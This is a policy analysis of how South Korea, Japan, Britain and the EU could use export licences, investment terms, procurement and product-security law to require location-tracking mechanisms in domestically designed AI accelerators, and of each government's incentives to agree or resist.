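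The South Korean government is closely involved with the country's AI chip designers. Its National Growth Fund co-led a $400 million investment in Rebellions in March 2026. Rebellions' chief executive, Sunghyun Park, told Gordon (2026), in *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government*, that the government wanted "one champion" and asked the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT to become customers. His account is probably too simple, because the same fund put $280 million into FuriosaAI seven months after the Rebellions investment.

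Dina (2026), in *FuriosaAI Series D*, puts FuriosaAI's production of its RNGD chip at 20,000 units in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. The 2026 output has about as much computing power as 5,200 H100s, a small fraction of 1% of the tracked market. The company names Samsung SDS and LG Group as customers in its announcement, *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D* (Design & Reuse). According to 권 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화*, FuriosaAI opened a Singapore subsidiary in September to sell across Asia and the Pacific, and is seeking customers in the Middle East, Europe and the United States.

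DeepX makes low-power chips for cameras, robots and factory machines. A duty limited to data-centre products above the thresholds would not cover its DX-M1 chip, and there is little reason to cover it.

Samsung designs the neural processing units inside its phone processors. In 2024 it announced Mach-1, a data-centre accelerator developed with the internet company Naver, but the partnership broke down that year, and Samsung does not appear to sell an accelerator of its own. Samsung matters here mainly because it manufactures Rebellions' chips.

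A change of ownership could change which country is responsible for these companies. FuriosaAI turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025, and Nvidia held early talks with Rebellions in August 2026 about a partnership, an investment or possibly an acquisition. If Nvidia had bought Rebellions, a rule based on the parent's headquarters would have treated Rebellions as American.

### What the Foreign Trade Act could do

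South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export "strategic items", which the trade ministry lists in a public notice. According to Chambers' legal guide *Sanctions 2025*, the list generally follows four international regimes. The relevant one for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on controls for arms and dual-use goods. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so contested additions tend to stall. Wassenaar has no equivalent of 3A090, and there is no clear public sign that Korea has created one.

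Seoul could impose a control independent of the regimes. Asia Business Daily reported an amendment to the Act that lets the ministry list items under multilateral export control cooperation "equivalent" to the regimes. A July 2024 change to the Act's enforcement decree went further and gave a legal basis for controls independent of any regime, but Chambers records that the government had not used that power by 2025. When the ministry proposed another update to the list in July 2026, it again cited coordination among the regimes, according to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026).

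South Korea's treatment of quantum computers suggests that officials in Seoul prefer to adopt a new control after other countries have. Several allies put quantum computers on their national lists in 2024 after Wassenaar members failed to agree. Korea then added them among 21 new items, and the ministry based the change on discussions within the export control regimes, Asia Business Daily reported. Seoul would be more likely to accept a request to list accelerators if Japan or the European Union had listed them first.

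Listing a chip would only mean that exporting it needs a licence. The security requirement would have to be a condition of that licence, and the same amendment to the Act introduced penalties for breaking such conditions. The ministry could, for example, issue a broad licence for sales to Japan on condition that Rebellions keeps an inventory, and require a location check for sales to Malaysia. These conditions would not oblige companies to build a security mechanism into every chip, since they could still sell chips without one in Korea.

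The Act also covers the two designers unequally. Samsung makes Rebellions' chips in Korea, so a sale to Saudi Arabia is a Korean export, and customs can hold the shipment. TSMC makes FuriosaAI's chips in Taiwan. If they go from there to Singapore, Korea can require a licence for transferring the design to TSMC, but only if it lists the technology as well as the chip. The Act also requires a licence for brokering strategic items between two foreign countries, but this may not cover a company selling its own product. A sale that the Singapore subsidiary signs and delivers is even harder to control. A Korean rule that looked neutral would therefore burden Rebellions more than FuriosaAI, and might give Rebellions a reason to move production to TSMC.

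Under the existing list, some chips below the performance limits count as strategic items because of their built-in information-security functions, a researcher from Korea's trade security agency explained at a government briefing in November 2026. 김 (2026), in *해외서 AI 접속만 해도 수출통제?"…국내 기업 대응 고심*, reports that products using encryption only to authenticate users or prevent tampering can qualify for an exception. But a supplier that adds a new encryption function to its software must have it reclassified. If the ministry treated chip firmware the same way, a designer that made its chip easier to track by adding signed location replies could face a new classification, and perhaps a licence requirement. The ministry could avoid this by stating that chip security mechanisms fall within the exception.

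### Korea's AI and chip laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates what companies do with AI models. It requires transparency towards users and sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses and for models trained with very large amounts of computing. The last group is defined by the number of operations used in training, so the rule puts no duty on the chips' designers. The special act on the semiconductor industry, which the National Assembly passed in early 2026, covers subsidies, industrial sites and infrastructure.

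A separate law protects "national core technologies" from leaking abroad. *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대* (주, 2026) reports that the government announced in October 2026 that it would extend reviews under the law to sales of overseas subsidiaries and to more foreign takeovers. That could matter if a foreign company tries to buy Rebellions or FuriosaAI, but the law controls knowledge and ownership, so it doesn't cover finished accelerators in customers' racks.

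Servers in Korea have to meet product rules for electrical safety and radio interference. Those rules would be a poor basis for a location check, which is unrelated to either purpose. A general duty covering sales inside Korea would therefore need a new statute.

The South Korean government could also impose the requirement without a law, because it invests in chip designers. The $280 million it put into FuriosaAI would be worth nearly 10% of the company at the round's valuation of about $2.9 billion. Ministries and state funds could make a security mechanism a condition of investment, research grants or public purchases, starting with the next chip. Both data-centre chip designers take public money, so this would cover almost every relevant company. It would not bind a future designer with only private investors, and another government might not accept a shareholder agreement as equivalent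 to a law.

### Why Seoul might agree

Korea needs American chips far more than it needs buyers for its own. In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and several large companies, 13 times the number of chips that FuriosaAI is making this year. Rebellions, the national champion, is also tying itself to Nvidia. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Rebellions would connect its next processor, the R200, to Nvidia's systems, and that SK Telecom planned to install the combined system. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026) reports that the science ministry hopes this will open foreign markets to Korean companies. Both Korean designers also depend on American design software, as nearly all chip designers do.

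Washington has more leverage through Samsung and SK Hynix. Their Chinese factories make a substantial part of their memory chips and need American tools and parts. In 2025 BIS withdrew the two companies' open-ended permission to supply these factories, then replaced it with an approval for 2026. Getting Washington to renew that approval matters far more to Seoul than keeping FuriosaAI free of an inventory rule. The 2025 trade deal adds to the pressure, since Korea promised $350 billion of investment in return for a 15% tariff on most of its goods.

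Korea has leverage too, because SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and Nvidia can't build its accelerators without it. A threat to withhold memory isn't very believable, since doing so would hurt Korea's two most valuable companies. But the leverage should still help Seoul bargain over the terms, such as whether location records stay in Korea.

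The designers' strongest commercial reason to accept the requirement is easier access to markets in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. FuriosaAI set up its regional sales office in Singapore two months before BIS added Singapore to the places where accelerators need a US licence. Its sales there now generally need US permission, as they do in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A promise from BIS to accept Korean licences for tracked chips would help the company most in these markets.

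Membership in a friendly grouping does not replace such a promise. When Korea and Japan joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain partnership, Heidlage and Kolluru expected members to get some relief from export controls (*US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*). Singapore also signed the founding declaration, but faced a new licence requirement less than a year later.

### Why Seoul might refuse

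The Korean government is spending money to make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers. Gordon describes Rebellions' product as "sovereign silicon", and some customers presumably buy it for that reason. The product would lose part of its appeal if each chip reported its location and user to BIS. Keeping the timing server and its records in Korea would address much of this concern, but not the complaint that Washington wrote the rule.

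China is the other reason for caution. It buys about a fifth of Korea's exports, and it has shown it will punish a Korean company for working with the United States. In October 2025 it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, then suspended the sanctions the following month. Seoul would have to worry that Beijing would see even a location check as Korea joining an American blockade.

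Wang (2026), in *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference chips*, reports that Rebellions is preparing to list its shares in Korea in the first half of 2027. New compliance costs would be unwelcome just before the listing. But investors would also want to know whether the company risks an American trade ban, and a clear Korean rule would help answer that question.

Neither the Korean government nor any of these designers appears to have taken a public position on chip tracking or the Chip Security Act, though they have said a little about US chip rules in general. In April 2026 the trade ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with ten companies and industry associations from the chip, AI and quantum sectors, and briefed them on American export-control bills and Chinese supply-chain rules. The official in charge, Yang Gi-uk, promised to put the national interest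 first (안, 2026, *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화*). His promise doesn't commit Seoul to a position, but a government that consults companies before negotiating is unlikely to accept a text that Washington has already finalized.

이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose orders under the November 2026 rule, because designers in five more countries can no longer use a transistor count to show that a chip is uncontrolled. Six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS had approved to certify those counts are Korean, so Korean companies already check chips for a foreign regulator. Seoul could ask the same companies to report to the government how many accelerators they finish.

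At the November briefing, a Korean chip designer's representative said that when the company sells servers to foreign intermediaries or cloud companies, it has trouble finding out who the final user is and what the servers are for. A location check would solve only part of this problem, but it would give a small company some evidence that it had not helped a smuggler. At the same event, Lee Tae-jin, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, called for checks on how customers use a product after delivery. Lee was talking mostly about cloud software, but chip tracking rests on the same idea.

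### The Japanese designers

The requirement would cover fewer companies in Japan than in South Korea, and they export less. Preferred Networks, an AI company in Tokyo, developed its MN-Core accelerators for its own supercomputers and later began to sell servers and rent out computing. No good public count of its sales to others exists. The company advertises 393 trillion 16-bit operations per second for MN-Core 2, which puts the chip well into the top tier. Accelerators in the company's own data centre are among the least likely to be smuggled, so an annual inventory should be enough for those machines.

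Preferred Networks may have its next chips made elsewhere. In 2024 Samsung announced an order from the company for chips on its 2-nanometre process. In January 2025 Preferred Networks also agreed to work with the cloud company Sakura Internet and with Rapidus, a state-backed foundry in Hokkaido that aims to start volume production in 2027. A Japanese accelerator made by Samsung in Korea would be exported under Korean law, whereas one made by Rapidus would be exported from Japan, and Tokyo could license the shipment. Rapidus's chips would also remain subject to the EAR because it uses American equipment and IBM process technology.

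Fujitsu's Monaka is a general server processor, the kind of chip that the June text of the Chip Security Act excludes. Fujitsu is supplying the processors for Japan's next national supercomputer, and Nvidia is supplying the GPUs. EdgeCortix, another Tokyo company, makes accelerators for devices outside data centres, and these fall well below the thresholds. PEZY Computing designs processors for supercomputers. SoftBank may matter more than any of these companies because it owns Graphcore in Britain and bought the American processor designer Ampere in 2025. Under a rule based on a designer's ultimate parent company, Japan would be responsible for chips designed in Bristol and California.

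### What Japanese export law could do

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission from the trade ministry, METI, to export listed goods or technology. According to METI's *国際輸出管理レジーム会合の合意事項等に係る省令改正等の概要について* (2023), Article 48 covers goods, Article 25 covers technology, cabinet orders list the broad types, and a ministerial ordinance gives the technical specifications. If a cabinet order already lists a type of item, METI can often change what that listing covers by rewriting the ordinance.

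Japan has been more willing than Korea to impose controls without agreement in the regimes. It did so for chipmaking equipment in 2023, and for quantum computers and some advanced chip technology in 2024. METI's outline of the December 2023 revision justified it by what the regimes had agreed. METI's *輸出貿易管理令等の改正の概要について* (2025), on the revision of November 2025, adds that Japan is acting as a "responsible technology-holding country" in view of the international situation. METI has therefore already made the argument it would need to control accelerators. Before proposing a new entry, an official should check whether the current ordinance already has one that matches 3A090, because the label "important and emerging technologies" in METI's outline is too broad to show this.

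The procedure is quick. CISTEC's *２０２５年度定例のリスト改正等について* (2025), a commentary from Japan's main export-control association, gives the dates for the same revision. METI opened public comments on 4 September 2025, the cabinet approved the changes on 11 November, and the new list took effect on 14 February 2026. The process took 163 days, and CISTEC considers the final three months' notice unusually long. Japan could therefore list accelerators well within a 240-day deadline, though it would have trouble meeting a 150-day one.

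METI can attach conditions to a permit, so it could require a location check for risky destinations, much as Korea could. METI's *外国為替令等（補完的輸出規制等）の改正の概要について* (2025) describes measures, in force since 9 October 2025, against the diversion of unlisted goods through "Group A", the countries Japan trusts most. METI can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs permission even if the first buyer is in a Group A country. This would help with a suspicious order for 500 accelerators, but only if METI knew about the order.

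Japanese law, like Korean law, has a gap for chips made in Taiwan, and Japan's is probably wider. Its rules on brokering between foreign countries mostly concern arms, and apply to dual-use goods only where there is a risk of use in weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary sale of MN-Core chips from Taiwan to Malaysia would not be covered. METI could instead use its "public-private dialogue" scheme, under which a company reports in advance that it plans to transfer certain important technologies abroad and then discusses the risks with the ministry. METI has expanded the list of technologies twice since April 2025. If it added accelerator designs, it would learn when a designer was about to send one to a foreign foundry, and could agree security measures with the designer before any chips were made.

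Japan has no existing duty on domestic sales that the requirement could build on. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets principles and gives the government a coordinating role, but it contains no penalties for companies and no rules on chips. The Economic Security Promotion Act lets ministers screen important equipment before operators install it in sectors such as electricity and telecoms, but this covers only some data centres. Subsidy conditions could reach further. In 2024 METI approved up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies building AI computing facilities, most of it for Sakura Internet, and a future round could require recipients to account for their chips, whoever designed them.

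### Tokyo's incentives

Japan has little reason to risk its trade deal or its access to American technology over the right to sell a few untracked accelerators. It buys most of its AI computing from Nvidia, and even its flagship supercomputer will depend on Nvidia's GPUs. In the 2025 trade deal, it promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, also in return for a 15% tariff. By 2025 it had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus, which depends on American tools and on IBM.

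Japan's leverage is in materials and machines. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, and Tokyo Electron dominates the market for the machines that apply it. As with Korean memory, Japan is unlikely to threaten to cut off supplies because doing so would cause too much damage at home. It did use this position once against South Korea, in July 2019, when METI gave three days' notice before requiring individual licences for exports of three chipmaking materials to Korea during a dispute over wartime labour. The two governments restored each other's trusted status in 2023, but Korean officials may still hesitate over any scheme that gives METI a say over Korean chips.

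China is less able to deter Japan than South Korea from adopting the requirement, partly because its relations with Japan are already so bad. China buys about 18% of Japan's exports, and in January 2026 it restricted dual-use exports to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. The requirement would affect chips that Japan hardly sells to China, so adopting it might not worsen relations much. Companies that depend on Chinese rare earths would probably disagree, and Tokyo Electron, which earns about 40% of its revenue in China, has more to lose from retaliation than Preferred Networks could gain from a better licensing arrangement.

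METI, Preferred Networks and Fujitsu appear to have made no public statement on chip tracking. Japan's accelerator exports are so small that the subject may not have come up, so the silence does not imply consent.

### The shortest legal path in each country

In Korea, the trade ministry could use its 2024 powers to list accelerators at the 3A090 thresholds and make a chip security mechanism a condition of the export licence. This could take only months, since the amendment that added quantum computers had a 20-day comment period and took effect in February 2025. State funds could also require the mechanism in the contracts for their next investments in Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Those contracts would cover domestic sales and shipments from Taiwan until parliament passed a law.

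A Korean law would be hard to time. Korea holds a general election in April 2028, and any bill still pending when the National Assembly's term ends on 29 May lapses. If the United States finished its own rule on 31 December 2027 and gave allies 240 days, a Korean bill would have five months to pass, interrupted by the election, or would have to start again in the new Assembly with three months left. The government would need to introduce the bill in 2027, while the American rule was still a draft. The main obstacle is applying the requirement to domestic chip sales. Ministers would be asking the Assembly to impose costs on companies the state partly owns because American officials worry that someone might later resell their chips.

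Japan's quickest route is a cabinet order and a revised ordinance, followed by permits with conditions, which METI could complete in about half a year. METI could use the dialogue scheme for designs going to foreign foundries, and subsidy terms for domestic data centres. A statute covering every accelerator sold in Japan would be much harder to justify, since nearly all of them are Nvidia's. Nvidia's Japanese customers, such as SoftBank and Sakura Internet, would have to comply, and they would ask why Japan needs a new law to track American chips that Nvidia can already locate.

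## Securing the requirement in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain and the European Union already require a licence to export powerful AI chips, which South Korea doesn't appear to do. Since late 2025 both have used the same wording, which covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The American threshold is 4,800, and lower for dense chips, so the United States controls some European accelerators that no European government controls. Neither Britain nor the EU requires the chips to have a security mechanism, but their laws give officials a stronger basis for adding that requirement than Korean or Japanese law does.

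### The British designers

Fractile, which works in London and Bristol, designs chips for running trained models. In November 2026 it raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion, with two state investors taking part, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). OLIX, a younger rival founded in 2024, also has state investment. It raised $220 million in its first large round, according to the UK Government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. Lumai, an Oxford University spin-out, computes with light instead of electrons. None of the three appears to sell in volume yet, so each could still design a protected key into its early products.

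Graphcore is older and has sold chips for years. It advertises 350 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its Bow processor, which gives a TPP of 5,600, above the American threshold but below the British one.

Arm has mostly licensed designs to other companies, but it now produces its own processor for AI agents, according to the UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The chip is a general-purpose processor, so, like Fujitsu's Monaka, it would fall outside the Chip Security Act. The plan also names Oriole Networks and Salience Labs, which work on optical links between chips and would not need to be covered.

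SoftBank owns Graphcore and most of Arm, so a rule based on the ultimate parent would put both under Japanese jurisdiction. The British state can also ask for terms when it invests in Fractile, but it has no such opportunity with Graphcore. But British export law applies to anyone who sends controlled goods or designs out of the country, so Graphcore's engineers in Bristol need the same licences as Fractile's. American jurisdiction depends on TSMC's machines, so ownership doesn't affect it either.

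A Chinese owner would matter more, because BIS denies authorised status to designers with Chinese parent companies. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must get approval for a stake of more than 25% in a British company in fields such as computing hardware, and ministers can block the deal or attach conditions.

### What British export law already covers

Britain first listed AI chips in 2024, without waiting for consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Ministers amended the control list on 12 March and the change took effect on 1 April, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Issues General Licence for Exports of Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies*. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, though a general licence soon covered the EU, the United States, Japan, Australia and some other countries. A change that takes effect in 20 days would easily meet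 any deadline the United States is likely to set.

The original entry, in the UK Government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 6,000 and could exchange 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. In December 2025 Britain replaced it with the EU's wording, which has no test for data transfer. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a notice from the office that issues British export licences, explains that this keeps Great Britain's rules in line with those in Northern Ireland, where the EU list applies directly. Britain could still lower its threshold to the American level, but if it did so alone, its rules would again differ from Northern Ireland's.

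The change of wording may also have dropped the optical processors of Lumai, one of the three new British designers, from the list. The 2024 entry expressly included processing units that use photonics, whereas the EU entry and 3A090 refer to "digital processing units". Lumai's processors may therefore fall outside all three lists, however fast they are. Governments drafting a common rule could copy the older British text, which set the TPP of analogue units at 8 times the number of operations they perform per second, in trillions.

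For a common rule, the most useful part of the 2024 entry was its control on technology. It required a licence to send the technology for developing or producing a listed chip abroad, even electronically. The EU list has a general note to the same effect, so the control very probably remained in force after the change.

Suppose Fractile finishes a chip with a TPP of 10,000. It needs a British licence to send the layout to TSMC. The Export Control Joint Unit could grant one on condition that every chip made from the layout has a security mechanism and that Fractile reports how many it sells and to whom. If TSMC later ships some of the chips straight to Malaysia, British customs officers never see them. But if those chips lack the mechanism, Fractile has broken a licence condition, which is an offence under the 2008 Order.

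The same condition would cover chips that come back to Britain. No British factory can make an advanced accelerator, so every design has to be sent abroad, even for chips that will be sold in Britain. One licence could therefore cover domestic sales, exports and direct shipments from Taiwan, without a new Act of Parliament.

This route has three weaknesses. The government gets only one good opportunity to impose a condition on each design, because it can't easily add one after TSMC has the design file. A company could also argue in court that a rule about chips sold in Manchester has little to do with export control. The government's best answer is that the chips might be resold abroad, which is the same answer the United States would have to give Seoul. Finally, the route doesn't cover chips below the 6,000 threshold, such as Graphcore's Bow.

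### British product law

Britain's product security law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, protects consumers who use connected goods such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers. Manufacturers must avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. Ministers can add requirements by regulation, but only to protect consumer products and their users. Data-centre accelerators are not consumer products, and the danger from smuggling them is to people other than their users.

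A general duty on sales in Britain would need a new Act. The government introduced the bill for the 2022 Act in November 2021, and manufacturers had to comply from April 2024, 29 months later. If the final American rule came in December 2027 and allies then had 240 days to act, Britain would have to introduce its bill well before the rule came out. Britain has more time to legislate than South Korea because its next general election is not due until August 2029.

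### Britain's purchase commitment

The UK government is about to become the first large customer of all three new designers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. In November 2025 it announced an "advance market commitment" for AI hardware, a binding promise to buy a product not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification (UK Government, 2025). The budget rose from £100 million to £150 million in June 2026. On 6 December the government awarded them contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).

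The terms concern performance. According to the UK Government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the chips must outperform current state-of-the-art hardware, and the successful ones will go into the AI Research Resource, the country's network of public supercomputers. The parties agree the specifications beforehand, so adding a location check now would probably mean renegotiating them. But the government plans to spend another £250 million on specialised chips for the same programme, and could require a security mechanism in that tender from the start.

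The condition would matter for the chips a small designer sells to other buyers, since chips are unlikely to be smuggled out of a public supercomputer. The designer would have to develop the mechanism for its first customer, and would be unlikely to pay for a second version of the silicon without it. The designer could still disable the mechanism in firmware for other buyers, so the contract should require that it stay on in all chips of that design.

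Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* points out that the plan doesn't require the government to buy from British companies. That is a drawback for industrial policy, but it helps a common rule because American or Korean bidders would have to meet the same condition as British ones.

The three contracts average about £49 million, roughly a tenth of what Fractile raised in November. A company with that much money could turn down a contract over a condition it disliked, but it would be less willing to annoy a government that is also its shareholder and issues its export licences.

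Export finance could help apply the requirement to foreign sales. According to the hardware plan, UK Export Finance, which lends to exporters and guarantees their loans, is exploring ways to fund British hardware in overseas data centres. As a lender, it could require that the chips be tracked, even if they shipped directly from Taiwan to the Gulf.

### Why London might agree or refuse

Britain depends on American accelerators. In September 2025 Nvidia and its partners announced plans to install up to 120,000 Blackwell GPUs in the country, far more than the British designers Fractile or OLIX could supply soon. Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement that month, but Washington paused it in December over unrelated trade disputes. British ministers therefore have reason to think a dispute over chip rules could spread to other matters.

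Britain's investment in chip designers makes American control harder to accept. Ministers justified the Fractile investment partly as a way to strengthen "sovereign capabilities". As in Korea, a permanent American record of the chips' locations would make the chips less appealing. A British-run server that gave BIS only a yes or no answer would do less harm.

The government also wants to market security as a British speciality. It is spending £18 million on hardware security research and promoting CHERI, a British processor technology that prevents many attacks on a computer's memory. The engineers who work on CHERI could also work on protecting a chip's key, although CHERI doesn't locate chips. The Export Control Joint Unit has promised to help chip start-ups with licence applications, and it could offer quicker decisions to companies that build a mechanism into their chips.

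### The designers in the European Union

The EU has more designers than Britain, but fewer with a data-centre accelerator ready to sell. Axelera AI of the Netherlands began with Metis, a chip for cameras and factory machines, and followed it with the more powerful Europa. It is also developing a data-centre chip called Titania with up to €61.6 million of European public money. The French company VSORA designed Jotunn8 to run large models in data centres, and TSMC makes it.

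SiPearl, also French, designs general processors for supercomputers. Openchip of Barcelona is working on accelerators based on RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions that no single company controls. Axelera and Openchip take part in DARE, a €240 million European project to build supercomputer chips on RISC-V. Euclyd, a small Dutch company, has announced an accelerator for large models.

The table applies the American and European thresholds to the speeds that designers advertise.

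| Designer | Chip | TPP | US list | UK and EU lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore (UK) | Bow | 5,600 | 3A090.a | Not covered |
| Axelera AI (Netherlands) | Metis | 1,712 | Neither tier, because not sold for data centres | Not covered |
| Axelera AI | Europa | 5,032 | 3A090.a | Not covered |
| VSORA (France) | Jotunn8 | 25,600 | 3A090.a | Covered |
| SiPearl (France) | Rhea1 | General processor | Probably neither tier | Not covered |

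Axelera would need a US licence to sell its Europa chip to a Saudi buyer unless an exception applied, but the EU list would not require one. The EU list would also not cover FuriosaAI's RNGD, which has a total processing performance of 4,096. A common rule would need a single threshold, and the Europeans could lower theirs more easily than BIS could lift controls on chips it already covers.

### How the EU divides control of exports

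Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821), the European Commission maintains a common list of controlled items, Annex I, that applies in all 27 member states. National authorities issue the export licences and set their conditions. A French chip sold in Germany doesn't need an export licence, because it stays inside the EU's customs territory.

Until 2025 the Commission updated the common list only with items that the international regimes had agreed, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. That gave Russia an indirect veto through Wassenaar. The Commission avoided this veto in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which added AI chips to the list under the number 3A501.a.16. All the member states had told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had accepted further commitments "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the Commission treated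 those commitments as grounds for amending the list.

The new list took effect on 15 November 2025, 176 days after the member states' message. At that speed, the EU could lower its chip threshold within a 240-day deadline but not within 150 days. The procedure also depended on all 27 governments accepting the commitments, so a single government that wanted to protect a company or avoid offending China could probably have stopped it.

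The Commission used the same approach in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the new items included some advanced computing chips. The update took effect on 20 November, and *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software company AEB, confirms that it extended the entry for integrated circuits. Officials therefore need to check the current text before relying on the 2025 figures. Britain's update was due to follow on 1 December, according to a government notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

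Member states can also keep national lists for reasons of public security or human rights. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the lists that Spain, the Netherlands and Finland had notified by July 2026. The Dutch list covers chipmaking equipment, and the Finnish list covers high-performance chips such as GPUs.

Article 10 lets one country use another's control list. If Finland's entry covered Axelera's Europa chips, and the Dutch authorities suspected that a shipment of them would end up somewhere dangerous, they could tell Axelera that it needed a licence. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* confirms that the Finnish entry differs from the EU's and still applies to chips that only Finland lists. Article 10 also requires the authorities to warn the exporter about the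 particular shipment, so they can't use it to impose a standing duty on every chip.

The design file is also the better opportunity to impose the requirement in the EU. Sending controlled technology to Taiwan electronically counts as an export, and the EU's general authorisation for close partners doesn't include Taiwan. If VSORA's next chip were above the threshold, the company would need a French licence before TSMC could start work on it. France could make a security mechanism a condition of that licence, and the condition would also cover chips that VSORA later sold in Paris or Berlin.

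The Commission can't impose that condition itself, since it doesn't issue licences. The Netherlands, France and Spain are home to all the EU designers named here, so their three licensing offices could start by agreeing on a standard condition, without waiting for all 27, and invite the others to copy it. If the others didn't, a new company could do its design work in the most lenient country.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

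The EU also has the broadest product security law of any jurisdiction considered here, the Cyber Resilience Act. It applies to almost any hardware or software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, wherever its maker is, so a Korean accelerator sold in Germany is covered as fully as a French one. The Act doesn't cover chips shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, and it probably doesn't cover chips that a cloud company such as Google designs for its own data centres and never sells.

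Manufacturers must assess the security risks of a product, protect it against unauthorised access, and ship it without known exploitable flaws. They must provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

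None of these duties requires a chip to report its location. A location check would help a government enforce its export policy against dishonest users, which is outside the Act's purpose of protecting users from attackers. The Commission can move products into stricter categories without new legislation, but Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to add a location check to the basic requirements.

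Some of the Act's requirements still give designers a reason to protect the firmware and secret key that a location check relies on. If smugglers extracted the keys from a batch of accelerators and used them to fake replies, the designer might have to report an exploited flaw within a day. European authorities would then know that the mechanism had failed.

Other requirements of the Act could conflict with location checks. Designers must limit the data a product processes to what its purpose needs, and limit the number of interfaces an attacker could use. A function that replies to outside servers for years adds an interface and creates data the customer doesn't need. The customer must also be able to opt out of the security monitoring that the Act requires, and some would claim the same right over location checks. A law requiring the checks would resolve most of these conflicts, because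 the data would then serve a legal purpose. A designer that added the checks only to satisfy BIS would have a weaker case.

Adding the mechanism could also make certification harder. The Act puts chips with security-related functions in a stricter category, and their makers must follow an approved standard or pay an outside body to assess the product. Adding a protected key could move a start-up's chip into that category. The Commission could prevent this by stating that a location check doesn't by itself change a chip's category.

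Member states have limited freedom to act alone. They can't block the sale of a compliant product for reasons the Act already covers, so a Dutch ban on untracked accelerators might not survive a legal challenge unless the government could justify it on national security grounds. The Act does let them set extra security requirements for products that public bodies buy.

Amending the Act would take too long to meet an American deadline. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, and its main duties will apply more than five years later. A separate regulation just for accelerators might go faster, but two years would be optimistic. For at least that long, the EU would have to rely on licence conditions and public contracts.

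### Blocking an American rule

European governments have resisted an American technology rule before. In June 1982 the United States tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline by extending its export controls to equipment that foreign companies made under American licences. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order four companies to ignore the controls, and France told its companies to deliver the equipment. The United States imposed trade bans on several of the companies but dropped the controls that November.

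The British Act is still in force, and the EU has had its own blocking statute since 1996. The EU statute forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws named in its annex, lets them recover damages in European courts, and keeps foreign judgments based on those laws from taking effect in the EU. The annex names American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran, but not the EAR. The Commission could add a chip security law by delegated act, unless the European Parliament or the member states objected.

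Adding the US requirement to the annex of the EU's blocking statute would harm the designers it was meant to protect. If VSORA put a location check in its chips to satisfy BIS, it would break European law. If it refused, BIS might ban trade with it, and TSMC, which the statute doesn't bind, would then stop making its chips. When the EU added the renewed Iran sanctions to the annex in 2018, large companies such as Total left Iran anyway, because access to the American market mattered more to them. A chip designer that could lose its foundry would have even less choice.

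The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is aimed at governments. It defines coercion as a foreign country using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The Commission investigates, the member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred, and talks follow. If the talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts.

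An American law that regulated all chips made with American tools would probably not meet that definition, because it would be directed at companies. A deadline for allies comes closer to meeting it. If the United States told France to pass an equivalent law within 240 days or see American rules applied to VSORA, it would be threatening a trade measure to change French law. The United States would reply that it was offering an exemption and that it had a genuine security concern, which the EU must take into account under the instrument. Still, the deadline is the method most open to this complaint, even though it leaves allies the most choice.

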